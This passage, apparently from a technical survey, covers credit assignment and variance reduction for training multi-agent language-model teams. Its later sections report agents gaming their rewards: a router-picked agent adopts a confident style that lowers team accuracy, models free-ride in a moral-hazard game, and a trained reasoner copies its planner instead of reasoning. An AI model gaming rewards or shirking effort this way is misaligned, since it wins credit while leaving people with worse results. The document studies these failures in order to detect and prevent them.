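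C3 ranked the alternatives using its four continuations, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.69 with the reference ranking, compared with 0.29 for the critic's. A second set of 16 continuations had a correlation of only 0.73 with the reference, so C3 was close to the best agreement possible with that reference. Giving the critic two or four times as much data didn't close the gap. However, a trained critic needs no new continuations, and a larger one might do better. The comparison leaves out points where every alternative scored the same, because those alternatives can't be ranked.

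Rankings were less reliable in longer chains. Chen and colleagues split the four continuations into two halves and checked whether both halves ranked the alternatives in the same order. For the opening message, the correlation between the halves was 0.64 in the two-agent chain, 0.16 in a three-agent chain and 0.01 in a ten-agent chain. The correlation fell mainly because the choice of opening message made less difference to the result. In the ten-agent chain, the first agent only restates the problem, and nine others can still change the outcome. When the same two agents took two turns each, the correlation was 0.46.

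The workflow closest to a deliberation used a planner, two parallel solvers and an integrator that read both solutions, and its correlation was 0.28. None of the workflows ended in a majority vote, so it is still unknown how well C3 can rank the early messages of an open discussion. If a group often recovers from a bad first message, C3 would have little effect to measure.

### Training with C3

Chen and colleagues then trained the two-agent chain with three kinds of credit. MAGRPO, a form of shared reward, extends GRPO to teams by giving every message in a run the same score. MAPPO extends PPO to teams and uses a critic to predict the expected reward at each step. Results with a limit of 512 tokens per message are averages over five training runs, while those with a limit of 2,048 tokens come from only one training run per method.

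| Method | MATH500, 512-token limit | MATH500, 2,048-token limit | Training tokens, 2,048-token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 88.5% | – |
| MAPPO | 69.3% | 88.9% | 192 million |
| MAGRPO | 74.5% | 89.0% | 214 million |
| C3 | 82.8% | 89.5% | 120 million |

Under the tight limit, C3 beat MAGRPO by 8.28 points on MATH500 (95% interval 7.48 to 9.08). The differences on the other three benchmarks could be due to chance. Two of those benchmarks are nearly saturated, and the third has only 30 problems.

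The 8-point gain did not hold with longer messages. With a 2,048-token limit, the untrained model already scored 88.5%, higher than any trained model under the 512-token limit, and C3 added one point. Some of the 8-point gain may therefore come from learning to finish within 512 tokens. C3's clearest result under the longer limit was on AMC23, where it raised accuracy from 75.8% to 81.1%, compared with 78.3% for MAPPO. MAGRPO's 89.0% comes from a checkpoint at step 250, before its training diverged. Its final model scored 1.9%.

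C3 used 37% fewer training tokens than MAPPO, even though it runs every alternative to the end, because it reuses each Reasoner message for several Actor answers. MAPPO and MAGRPO run the Reasoner and Actor eight times per question, which takes 16 messages. C3 samples two Reasoner messages and four Actor answers to each, so it gets eight final answers from 10 messages. However, it tries only two Reasoner messages per question instead of eight.

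An open discussion would take more compute, because each replaced message affects several agents over several rounds. Suppose three agents each write a first answer and revise it twice, and the trainer samples four alternatives per message and four continuations per alternative. Crediting a first answer takes 4 + 16 × 6 = 100 responses, because each continuation includes six revisions. Crediting a first revision takes 4 + 16 × 3 = 52. Crediting a last revision takes only 4, since the trainer can recount the vote without a continuation. Crediting all nine messages takes 468 responses, 52 times as many as the discussion itself. A trainer could reduce this by crediting a random sample of messages, or by using fewer alternatives and continuations.

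### Removing the Thinker

The Think–Solve experiments in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization* take the cheaper route of removing an agent. To credit the Thinker, whose reasoning the Solver normally reads before answering, Li and colleagues also let the Solver answer directly from the question, and compute

$$\Delta_{\text{Thinker}} = R_{\text{joint}} - R_{\text{solo}}.$$

The Solver-only answer is a fresh sample that does not depend on what the Thinker wrote, so it meets the condition for a baseline. The Solver cannot get a matching term, because without the Solver there would be no answer to grade. Its reward combines the joint score and the Solver-only score, with more weight on the joint score if the Thinker has been helpful in the past.

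Li and colleagues trained pairs of the same model on 7,500 MATH problems. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy changed when this credit replaced a shared reward under GRPO.

| Model | MATH500 | AIME25 | AMC23 | Gaokao2023 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +1.0 | – | +15.0 | −2.3 | +1.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.6 | – | +10.0 | +0.8 | +3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +2.2 | −3.3 | −12.5 | +2.0 | +1.5 |
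| Qwen3-4B base | +1.4 | −6.7 | +10.0 | −1.3 | +1.1 |

The credit improved all four models on MATH500, by 5 to 11 problems out of 500. The largest gains and losses are on AMC23, where each problem is worth 2.5 points, so a change of 12.5 points is five problems. Each figure comes from a single training run. Li and colleagues also tried another update rule, GSPO, on two pairs of identical models and one mixed pair. With OLMo-3-7B, the credit lowered MATH500 accuracy from 87.0% to 84.4%. Across all 33 comparisons, the credit did better than a shared reward in 20, worse in 10 and the same in 3.

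The two methods also used different amounts of computation. Li and colleagues sampled four attempts per question, which takes eight responses with a shared reward and twelve with the four Solver-only answers added. They don't claim an advantage at equal computation, and a shared reward with 50% more samples might have closed some of the gap.

They then removed the Thinker from the trained pairs to check that the Solver still used the Thinker's reasoning. MATH500 accuracy fell from 61.0% to 56.4% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 53.4% to 52.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 77.6% to 76.0% for Qwen2.5-7B, so the Thinkers were of some use. But the Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B Solvers, working alone, scored slightly higher than complete pairs trained with a shared reward (51.8% and 75.4%). For these two models, much of the gain seems to come from a better Solver rather than better collaboration.

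### Right on average, wrong about one message

The two papers' proofs about removal concern different quantities, so both hold even though they seem to conflict. Li and colleagues prove that subtracting the result without the agent leaves the expected update unbiased. Chen and colleagues prove that removal introduces a bias that more sampling cannot reduce, and they name Li and colleagues' method as an example.

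Suppose the Solver alone is right 20% of the time. Half of the Thinker's messages are good and raise this to 90%, and the other half are poor and raise it only to 50%. Averaged over the Thinker's messages, the Solver is right 70% of the time.

| Thinker's message | Solver's accuracy | Credit by removal | Credit against a typical message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 90% | +0.7 | +0.2 |
| Poor | 50% | +0.3 | −0.2 |

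Removal gives the poor message positive credit because even a poor message is better than none. If credit is meant to show how a message compares with what the Thinker usually writes, removal's credit is 0.5 too high for both the poor message and the good one, and repeating the Solver-only run doesn't reduce the error. But adding the same amount to every output's credit doesn't change the average policy gradient. On average, then, removal and comparison with the Thinker's usual messages both train the Thinker to write good messages rather than poor ones, and both give the good message 0.4 more credit than the poor one. In a single batch, removal can still reinforce a poor message.

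Chen and colleagues measured this offset on 150 MATH500 questions with a chain of three agents. They compared the success rate after the Reasoner's sampled messages with the rate after an empty message. On the 52 questions where the Reasoner's message strongly influenced the answer and its alternatives differed in value, the average difference was only +0.02. The difference varied widely between questions, with the middle half between −0.08 and +0.19. Some of that spread is due to chance, because each estimate comes from few runs. A message's credit can therefore have the wrong sign on a particular question even if removing the message seems to make little difference on average.

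Li and colleagues' procedure subtracts the average credit of the four attempts at each question, which cancels much of the offset but also most of the information in the Solver-only runs. Each attempt has its own Solver-only answer, and the differences between these answers that remain after the subtraction are mostly due to chance. A nonlinear rescaling before the subtraction preserves some effect of these runs, and the Solver's reward also differs from a shared reward, so the published gains don't isolate the benefit of removing the Thinker.

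The right comparison depends on what the trainer is deciding. If A always argues well enough to persuade two wrong peers, a re-run without A credits each of its arguments with +1, while replacement credits each with 0, because none is better than the rest. The +1 is a reason to keep A in the group, but the 0 is a better guide for updating A, since A has no weaker arguments to unlearn. When compute for training is limited, the trainer can use vote deletion for last-round answers, where it is sound and needs no extra compute, and run continuations only for messages that other agents later read.

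## Turning credit into a stable training signal

Vote deletion, re-runs and message replacement each score an agent's contribution. Two kinds of credit that agree on average can still train differently if one varies more from run to run. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that subtracting any baseline that does not depend on the agent's own output leaves the expected update the same as under a shared reward. Leave-one-out can therefore help only by reducing noise, which lets training use fewer runs or larger steps.

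### Three sources of noise

Write Ψ for the gradient of the log-probability of an agent's output, and X for the signal that multiplies it. The signal splits into

$$X = \bar{g} - \beta + \zeta,$$

where $\bar{g}$ is the expected reward once every agent in the round has written its output, β is the baseline, and ζ is random error that averages to zero. Ben-Gal and Tong show that the variance of the update is the sum of three parts:

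$$\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big[\Psi(\bar{g} - B^\star)\big]}_{\text{irreducible}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\|\Psi\|^2 (\beta - B^\star)^2\big]}_{\text{baseline mismatch}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\|\Psi\|^2 \zeta^2\big]}_{\text{estimation noise}}.$$

No signal of this form can reduce the first part. The second grows with the distance between the chosen baseline and the best one, $B^\star$, which is the average reward given the other agents' outputs, weighted so that outputs with larger gradients count more. The third is the randomness that the credit itself adds.

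In the earlier example, three independent voters are each right 80% of the time. A wrong answer is rare and has a gradient four times as long as a right one, so the best baseline in a split vote is 0.2 rather than 0.8.

| Signal | Irreducible | Mismatch | Estimation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward, no baseline | 0.22 | 4.08 | 0 | 4.30 |
| Shared reward minus its average | 0.22 | 1.21 | 0 | 1.43 |
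| Vote deletion, a tie scores one half | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Vote deletion, an actual coin settles ties | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Vote deletion removes most of the mismatch because it takes the other two votes into account. Breaking a tie in the recount with a coin flip, instead of scoring it as one half, more than doubles the noise and has no benefit (last row).

In a discussion, the third part also includes everything the agents write after the message being judged. No baseline removes this, but averaging over several continuations, as C3 does, reduces it.

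Trainers usually sample several attempts per question and subtract from each the average of the others, which can introduce another error. If a baseline ignores an agent's answer in the current attempt but uses its answers in the other attempts, it is no longer independent of the agent's answers once the trainer combines the attempts. Ben-Gal and Tong computed the resulting error exactly for 40 small routed systems and found that its median size was 17% of the length of the true gradient. Vote deletion avoids this error because each recount uses only the other agents' votes in the same attempt.

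### Paying only the agent whose answer was used

The table completes Ben-Gal and Tong's earlier example, in which a router picks the first of two agents 80% of the time and the trainer rewards only the chosen agent. The contribution is the change in expected reward compared with always using the second agent.

| First answer | Second answer | Payment if picked | Contribution | Reward taken from the second agent |
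|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| right | wrong | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| wrong | right | 0 | −0.8 | 0.8 |

In every row, the first agent's reward equals its contribution plus the reward it takes from the second agent. This excess doesn't bias training by itself. If the router picks the first agent 80% of the time regardless of what the agent writes, the excess doesn't depend on the agent's answer and acts as a baseline. Training becomes biased when the agent can influence the router.

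Suppose the first agent is right 60% of the time and the second 90%. The router picks the first agent half the time if it writes in a plain style and 80% of the time if it writes in a confident style. Switching to the confident style raises the first agent's average payment from 0.30 to 0.48 but lowers the system's accuracy from 75% to 66%. The second agent's average payment drops by 0.27, which exceeds the first agent's gain of 0.18 by 0.09, the same amount the system loses. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that, in general, training an agent on payment for being picked optimizes its own expected payment rather than the system's reward, and the error is the reward it takes from its competitors.

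They also trained eight toy systems small enough that every gradient could be computed exactly. In all eight, rewarding only the picked agent gave a worse final result than the shared reward.

### Noise measured in routed teams

The main experiments use routed systems, not discussions. Three copies of Llama-3.2-3B, each with its own trainable weights and role prompt, answer a GSM8K problem without access to one another's work. A router picks one answer, and training uses only that answer's grade. For each signal, Ben-Gal and Tong divided the average squared size of an agent's update by the same measure for a shared reward on the same answers, so a value below 1 means less noise than the shared reward.

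| Signal | Early in training | After training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact contribution | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Weighted estimate | 1.90 | 15.4 | 8.44 |
| Hybrid | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Payment only if picked (biased) | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The exact contribution requires a grade for every answer, so the researchers could compute it only as a check. The weighted estimate needs only the grade of the answer the router picks. A small network predicts whether each answer is right. When the router picks an answer, the trainer corrects the prediction by adding its error (the true grade minus the prediction) divided by the probability of that pick. The division keeps the estimate right on average because it accounts for the times the router didn't pick that answer. But if an answer with a 1% chance of being picked is chosen, its error is multiplied by 100. As the router became more confident,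 such low probabilities became common, and the noise rose from about twice that of a shared reward to more than fifteen times. The exact contribution and the weighted estimate have the same baseline, so any difference between them is estimation noise.

The hybrid drops the division from the baseline. It no longer accurately measures what the agent contributed, but the expected update stays correct because the baseline still doesn't depend on the agent's output. The hybrid also replaces the network's predictions with a count of the other sampled answers to the problem that reached the same number. When it used the network's predictions, the hybrid was noisier than a shared reward, at 1.10.

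Training voters is easier on checkable questions because a program can grade every final answer. Deleting a vote then gives its exact contribution without any weighting. The 0.37 is therefore a better guide to the possible gain than 1.90 or 0.73, although it comes from a router rather than a vote.

### Training with three agents and with nine

Lower noise did not improve training in the three-agent teams. Averaged over seven seeds, agents gained 4.6 percentage points on the GSM8K test problems after 500 updates with a shared reward, 3.4 with the weighted estimate and 3.3 with the hybrid. These differences are within the variation between seeds. Ben-Gal and Tong had preregistered four predictions about these runs, and all four failed. One agent trained with the hybrid fell from 54% accuracy halfway through training to 22% at the end, as more of its answers lacked the required final line.

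A shared reward has more noise to remove in larger teams. Before training, with a router that picks uniformly at random, a leave-one-out estimate had 0.41 times the noise of a shared reward in a team of three, 0.15 times in a team of six and 0.09 times in a team of nine. These figures are for one agent role, and the other role tested was similar. The estimate is the same weighted one as before, with agreement as the predictor. The uniform router gives every answer at least a one in nine chance of being picked, even in the largest team.

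The nine-agent experiment compared training signals within the same team. Three agents stayed untrained. The other six were split between two roles, with three identical copies in each role, and each of the three learned from a different signal. Luck that affected the whole team therefore affected all the signals alike.

| Learning rate | Gain, shared reward | Gain, leave-one-out | Collapsed, shared reward | Collapsed, leave-one-out |
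|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | +0.3 | +4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 0.00001 | +2.8 | +4.9 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 0.00002 | −11.7 | +8.3 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 0.00004 | −45.2 | −7.5 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| 0.00008 | −58.4 | −49.7 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

At the three lowest learning rates, which formed the registered test, the leave-one-out copy beat the shared-reward copy in 24 of 30 comparisons (p = 0.000075). The leave-one-out copy's best learning rate was twice the shared-reward copy's. With each at its own best rate, the leave-one-out copy gained 5.5 percentage points more, but the 95% interval runs from 0.1 to 20 points.

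Leave-one-out also beat rewarding agents for being picked in 21 of 30 comparisons, which could be chance (p = 0.071). The uniform router gives the reward for being picked an advantage, because no agent can influence which answer the router picks, which removes the bias.

These agents never read one another's answers. In a discussion, the same noise argument holds for last-round votes, but herding makes agents' votes correlated, and nobody has measured how much noise leave-one-out removes in that case.

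### What division by the standard deviation does

These results all use plain updates, in which the trainer only subtracts an average. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the attempts, which raised the hybrid's noise from 0.73 to 1.92 times that of a shared reward. After the division, the squared advantages for a question have the same average however little the attempts differ, unless they are all equal. The division therefore scales up a signal that had little noise because its values were small. Clipping every update to a fixed maximum length, another common safeguard, also raised the noise, to 1.61 times that of a shared reward.

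The same step erases differences in size that the reward was meant to express. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model after pretraining, shows that a lone success among 16 attempts receives an advantage of +3.75 whether it beat the failures by 1.0 or by 0.1. A group term of +0.5 in one attempt out of 16 would therefore get the same advantage as a full point. *Rufus-Air* drops the division and keeps only the subtraction in the stage that trains a search agent. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that when rewards on a question barely vary, dividing by their spread amplifies the random part of the update in inverse proportion to the variance.

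Division can also cancel the weight a trainer puts on one part of the reward. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) derives this for agents that earn a small bonus at every step. If only the bonus differs between attempts, its weight appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. The two-part reward is vulnerable to this because its group term is so often zero. With nine independent agents that are each right 80% of the time, an agent's group term is zero in all four attempts on 83% of questions. Suppose the agent's local terms on one of these questions are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The advantages are 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58, and cutting the weight of the local term to a tenth leaves them unchanged.

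One remedy, proposed in *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), is to standardize each reward separately before adding them. In the paper's example of two attempts and two rewards that can each be 0 or 1, GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 whether the total rewards are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2. GDPO gives −1.41 and +1.41 in the second case. The experiments trained single models, with rewards for correctness, format and length. GDPO raised accuracy on AIME by up to 6.3 points over GRPO. In a tool-use task, removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation did as well on correctness, but the model did not learn the format.

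Rescaling the two parts of the reward separately has a side effect. For example, suppose an agent makes four attempts. In the first, it corrects its answer while its peers agree (local reward 1, group reward 0). In the second, it keeps a correct answer in a close vote (local reward 0, group reward 0.5). In the last two, it changes nothing.

| Attempt | Reward | GRPO on the sum | Each part rescaled, then added |
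|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 1.0 | +1.51 | +1.15 |
| Decisive vote | 0.5 | +0.30 | +1.15 |
| No change | 0 | −0.90 | −1.15 |
| No change | 0 | −0.90 | −1.15 |

The repair was worth twice as much as the decisive vote, but separate rescaling makes them count equally. Rescaling this way in effect sets the weights, which differ from question to question.

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) proves, in a simplified model with exact gradients, that dividing by each question's own standard deviation can still make training converge faster than subtraction alone. The benefit should appear while the questions differ widely and mostly disappear once only a few similar ones remain unsolved. Dividing by one number for the whole batch rescales the credits without the distortions of per-question division, because it keeps their relative sizes across questions.

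Whose rewards enter the average also matters. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, studied teams with specialized roles, where some agents act more often than others. If all agents share one mean μ and standard deviation σ, the squared size of agent k's update changes roughly by the factor

$$\frac{\sigma_k^2 + (\mu_k - \mu)^2}{\sigma^2},$$

where $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ describe the rewards in the steps where agent k was active. The factor can become very large for an agent that acts rarely and mostly in unusual runs, and the updates then spike. Standardizing each agent by its own figures sets the factor to 1. Compared with ordinary GRPO, this raised average accuracy by 5.6 points in a two-agent mathematics team and by 15.2 points in a three-agent search team.

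A deliberation with a fixed number of rounds is at less risk. Every agent acts equally often, so under a shared reward their rewards are identical and the factor is 1. Under a two-part reward, the agents' rewards differ, but the factor averages 1 across agents, so with three agents it cannot exceed 3. Separate figures for each agent are still safer and have no downside.

### Running averages and a squash

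Li and colleagues rescale an agent's leave-one-out term Δ in two stages. They first compare it with running averages of that agent's past terms and squash the result with the tanh function, which keeps it between −1 and 1:

$$r = \tanh\left(\alpha\,\frac{\Delta - \mu_\Delta}{\sigma_\Delta}\right).$$

Each update to the running statistics $\mu_\Delta$ and $\sigma_\Delta$ gives 99% of the weight to the old value, and α is 1. The trainer then normalizes the four values of r for each question as in GRPO, subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation.

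The second stage undoes most of the first, because GRPO's standardization cancels the subtraction of one constant and the division by another. The running averages therefore affect the advantages only through the nonlinearity of tanh. If the four attempts have only two different values of Δ, the nonlinearity has no effect either, and the advantages are the same as under plain GRPO.

When Δ takes three values, the squash changes the advantages. For the voters who are right 80% of the time, Δ has a mean of about 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.27. The squash turns a decisive right vote (+0.5) into 0.91, a vote that changed nothing into −0.35, and a decisive wrong vote (−0.5) into −0.98. This puts the helpful vote 1.26 above the neutral one and the harmful vote only 0.63 below it, although both started 0.5 away. If the four attempts have terms of 0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5, plain GRPO gives the harmful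 vote an advantage of −1.41, and the squashed version gives it −1.15. A leave-one-out term in a vote always lies between −1 and 1, so training has little need for the squash's protection from extreme values.

### Ranks in place of rewards

SoftRankPO, the rule with which Yang and Thomason replace the size of each reward with its rank, computes for K candidate actions

$$p_i = \left(\frac{\mathrm{rank}(R_i) + \tfrac{1}{2}}{K}\right)^{\tau}, \qquad A_i^\star = \Phi^{-1}(p_i),$$

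and then standardizes the scores $A_i^\star$. Ranks run from 0 for the lowest reward to K − 1 for the highest. $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the normal quantile, the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. The setting τ changes the contrast between high and low ranks. A penalty also keeps the policy close to the one that supervised training produced.

Suppose the three actions earn 2, 0 and −2. With τ = 1, the ranks 2, 1 and 0 become shares of 5/6, 1/2 and 1/6, then quantiles of 0.97, 0 and −0.97, then advantages of 1.22, 0 and −1.22. Rewards of 1, 0 and −1 have the same ranks and therefore the same advantages, so the advantages don't reflect how much the choice of action mattered. GRPO gives the same advantages in both cases too, because its division cancels a common factor. Of the rules considered here, only subtraction without a division for each question would make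 the advantages twice as large for the first set of rewards as for the second.

Ranking and GRPO differ when the gaps between rewards are uneven. In the cube problem, the agent that opened with 18 faces one peer with the right answer, 31, and another with 1001. Suppose ties score the average of the tied answers, and compare three possible results of the agent's choice:

| Result of the action | Reward | GRPO | SoftRankPO |
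|---|---|---|---|
| Concede, adopting 31 | 1.5 | +1.40 | +1.22 |
| Persist with 18 | −0.17 | −0.51 | 0 |
| Refine, arriving at 1001 | −0.5 | −0.89 | −1.22 |

The two wrong results are a third of a point apart, and the right one is 1.67 points above the better of them. Ranking makes both gaps equal, so it doesn't discourage the agent at all from keeping a wrong answer.

With so few actions, the other details of the formula have little effect. Raising τ from 0.5 to 5 moves each of the three advantages by less than 0.07. This fits Yang and Thomason's finding that training stayed stable across this range. They also report that τ = 0.8 raised GSM8K accuracy from 86.35% to about 88%, but if K was 3, that gain is hard to attribute to τ. When they rescaled the rewards by factors of 0.1, 1 and 10, GRPO's learning curves diverged while SoftRankPO's did not. Multiplying all rewards by a constant cannot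 change GRPO's advantages, so either the rescaling was not simple multiplication or another part of the training depended on the size of the rewards.

### Ties

Yang and Thomason prove that their scores average zero and have a variance close to 1 if all K rewards are distinct. The two-part reward rarely meets this condition. On a yes-or-no question with the peers' answers held fixed, the reward depends only on whether the action leaves the agent right or wrong, so at least two of any three actions earn the same reward.

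In the first case, an agent starts with a wrong answer and its peers disagree. Persisting and refining both fail and earn −0.5 each, while conceding to the correct peer succeeds and earns 1.5. In the second case, the agent and both peers are right and refining keeps the answer right, so all three actions earn 0. The advantages below are listed in the order Persist, Refine, Concede.

| Tie rule | Rewards −0.5, −0.5, 1.5 | Rewards 0, 0, 0 |
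|---|---|---|
| Tied actions keep their listed order | −1.22, 0, +1.22 | −1.22, 0, +1.22 |
| Random order | −1.22 and 0 in either order, then +1.22 | −1.22, 0 and +1.22 in any order |
| Tied actions share a rank | −0.71, −0.71, +1.41 | 0, 0, 0 |

In the second case, a sort that keeps the listed order discourages Persist and reinforces Concede, although the choice made no difference. Breaking ties at random is fair on average but adds noise where there was nothing to learn. Giving tied choices the same rank avoids both problems. Standardizing gives the same result whether the shared rank is the lowest, the highest or the average of the tied positions.

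The second case is common. If three agents are each right 80% of the time, independently, and refining breaks 5% of right answers, then at least 49% of choices fall into this case. The main text of *Learning to Deliberate* gives no rule for breaking ties. If the sorting code happened to list Persist last, training would have made Persist more likely in about half of all choices, even though the rewards did not favor it. A trainer should rule this out before taking a high Persist rate as a sign of good judgement.

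### What each kind of credit costs

The table shows the work needed to assign credit in one discussion where three agents each write a first answer and revise it twice, for nine responses in all. The last row uses four alternatives per message and four continuations per alternative, as in the earlier estimate for C3.

| Credit | Extra votes | Extra responses | Answers to grade, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
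| Shared reward | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Local term, first answer to last | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Vote deletion | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Shapley value by recounting | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Re-run without each agent | 3 | 12 | 7 |
| Replacement of all nine messages | 108 | 468 | 303 |

The shared-reward row applies to votes that produced a single winner. Grading takes almost no compute when a program compares two numbers, but it takes more when the program has to run a test suite or call another model. Generating responses usually takes the most compute. Ben-Gal and Tong's signals need no responses beyond those already sampled in training, and their whole nine-agent experiment, with 21 teams on rented graphics processors, cost about $55.

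When exact credit is expensive, a trainer can buy it for some outputs and estimate the rest. Ben-Gal and Tong work out which to buy. The probability of an exact evaluation should be proportional to

$$\frac{\|\Psi\|\,\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \eta^2}}{\sqrt{c}},$$

where η is the error of the cheap estimate, σ² the variance of the exact evaluation and c its cost. A correction for the sampling keeps the result right on average. The trainer doesn't know η in advance, so they spent a fifth of the budget on a random pilot to learn where the estimate tended to fail. On recorded answers from the three-agent teams, with enough budget to evaluate a quarter of them, this cut the remaining error of the weighted estimate to 24% of what random selection left. They have not used the rule in training.

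A credit that takes more computation is worth using only if it reduces noise more than spending the same computation on extra discussions with a shared reward. The variance of an average falls in proportion to the number of discussions, so a credit that multiplies the computation per discussion by m has to divide the variance by more than m. For independent voters, vote deletion easily meets this condition, with a variance of 0.40 against 1.43 for the shared reward and almost no extra computation. Re-running without each agent takes 21 responses instead of 9, so it has to bring the variance below 43% of the shared reward's. In the routed teams, the exact contribution would narrowly meet this condition at 37%, but a single re-run is itself random and adds estimation noise, as the real coin did.

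## Free-riding and how to detect it

An agent can earn a low-noise reward and still do very little. Researchers use "free-riding" for three behaviours: collecting reward for a success that peers produced, ceasing to contribute because the group manages without it, and copying a peer's right answer to earn the local term. The table shows what agent C receives in each case if its two peers hold the right answer throughout and the trainer computes the group term by vote deletion.

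| What C does | Shared reward | Local term | Group term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unearned reward: stays wrong | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Redundant work: corrects itself by its own reasoning | 1 | +1 | 0 |
| Copying: adopts the peers' answer without checking it | 1 | +1 | 0 |

The group term removes the unearned reward in the top row, but it also gives C no reward for correcting itself, so a redundant agent has no incentive to improve. The local term provides that incentive, although it rewards copying as much as reasoning.

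Unearned reward alone doesn't make an agent idle, because a right answer adds the same amount on average under the shared reward as under the group term. If each of C's peers is independently right 90% of the time, a right answer earns C an average of 0.18 more than a wrong one under either reward.

A small penalty on effort can outweigh that 0.18. Suppose C's answer is wrong, reworking it succeeds half the time, and a length penalty takes 0.1 off the reward for the extra tokens. Reworking raises the expected shared reward, or the expected group term, by only 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09, which is less than the penalty, so C learns to leave its wrong answer alone. The local term adds another 0.5 to the expected gain, which then exceeds the penalty.

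### When effort has a cost

In *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of agents in a simple cooking game. The pair earns 1 when an agent picks up an onion and 10 when it puts the onion in a pot, but each agent loses 0.2 for every move it makes. In all 30 training runs with a standard method, one agent learned to avoid moving and let its partner cook.

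A smaller game from the same paper has the same structure. Each of two agents gets a reward of 1 if at least one of them works, and working subtracts 0.4 from an agent's own reward. An agent whose partner works gets 1 for resting and 0.6 for working, so the pair can settle into only one of them ever working. To prevent this, Qu and colleagues train each agent against an adversary that makes its partner play somewhat worse. Resting then becomes risky because the partner may stop working too. With this training, free-riding disappeared from the cooking game.

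Language models can respond to the same incentives without any training. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, built a text game based on Holmstrom's theory of teams. Each of two agents must choose between options, one of which is secretly unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. An agent that helps by finding out loses a fee k, gives up a local reward of 0.35, and gains α, which depends on its share of the team reward. Helping therefore benefits the helper only if α > 0.35 + k. GPT-5.6 Sol never helped when α was just below that threshold and always helped when it was just above. But Claude Fable 5 helped in 97.9% of the cases where helping left it worse off, so not every model free-rides when it has an incentive to.

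Malenfant also found that a team can be accurate even when its agents are idle. Optimizing the prompt of another model, Muse Spark 1.1, for the game's score raised team success from 22.2% to 100%, but the rate at which agents looked up the unsafe option fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. In that version of the game, the option with the highest visible value was always the unsafe one, so the agents could avoid it without looking it up. When Malenfant changed which options were unsafe, team success with the same prompt fell to 12.5% in one version and zero in another.

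### The reasoner that stopped reasoning

Agents can also be idle when the reward doesn't penalize effort. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found this in a system called ReMA (*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, ICLR 2026). A planner breaks a mathematics problem into steps and monitors progress, and a reasoner carries out the steps. The two agents take turns and don't vote. They use the same model weights with different prompts, and both receive the same reward for the final answer on every turn.

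One problem asked for the number of ways to arrange the letters of ELLIPSE. The planner accounted for the repeated L but not the repeated E, and calculated 7!/2! = 2520 instead of the correct 1260. The reasoner wrote nothing. The planner then declared the problem finished, and the reasoner repeated 2520 as the final answer. In other cases the reasoner only summarized or copied what the planner had written.

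A pair of 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models scored 75.0% on MATH500 before training with ReMA and 74.4% after. Adding a prompt that told the trained agents to avoid trivial responses raised the score to 75.6%. The drop after training is three problems out of 500, so it is weak evidence that training did harm.

Measuring the agents' influence on each other gives stronger evidence of free-riding. Zhang and colleagues hid each message from the model and measured how much its predictions for the next message changed. The reasoner's influence rose slightly at the start of training and then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew. The trained pair averaged 51.97% across seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.08% for the same model trained to work alone, so adding the second agent did not help.

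### Can the loss function make agents idle?

Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to how the update treats length. ReMA divides each turn's contribution to the gradient by the number of turns T in the exchange:

$$g_t = \frac{1}{T} Z_t,$$

where $Z_t$ is what turn t would contribute without the division. Their theorem compares two exchanges that begin the same way and end with the same reward, a short one with $T_S$ turns and a long one with $T_L$. A turn in the short exchange gets the larger update whenever

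$$\frac{\|Z_t^{L}\|}{\|Z_t^{S}\|} < \frac{T_L}{T_S}.$$

For example, the update is larger in a two-turn exchange than in a six-turn one unless $Z_t$ is at least three times as large in the six-turn exchange. During the first 20 training steps, exchanges in which an agent wrote nothing or copied its partner had fewer turns. If such an exchange succeeds, training therefore reinforces each of its turns more strongly.

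The theorem shows that short exchanges get larger updates, but this does not mean that training will favour them, because the inequality also applies to failures. A turn in a short failed exchange gets a larger penalty, although the paper states that the penalty is smaller. If short and long exchanges succeed equally often, GRPO's positive and negative advantages cancel on average for both, and the division creates no preference for either.

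The experiments are a stronger reason to remove the division by T. When Zhang and colleagues put it back into their finished method, average accuracy on four benchmarks fell by 5 points. In a deliberation with a fixed number of rounds, T is the same in every attempt, so dividing by it can't favour short discussions. This bias is a concern only if the agents can end the discussion early.

### Rewarding influence and restarts

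Removing the division did not restore full collaboration, so Zhang and colleagues also added a reward for influence. For a message $s_t$ and the next message $s_{t+1}$, they compare two log-probabilities:

$$I_t = \log \pi(s_{t+1} \mid \text{history}) - \log \pi(s_{t+1} \mid \text{history without } s_t).$$

If the next message has a probability of 0.6 with $s_t$ visible and 0.3 without it, the influence is log 2, or about 0.69. A blank message scores about zero. The printed formula reverses the subtraction, which would give a negative score to a message that made the next one more likely.

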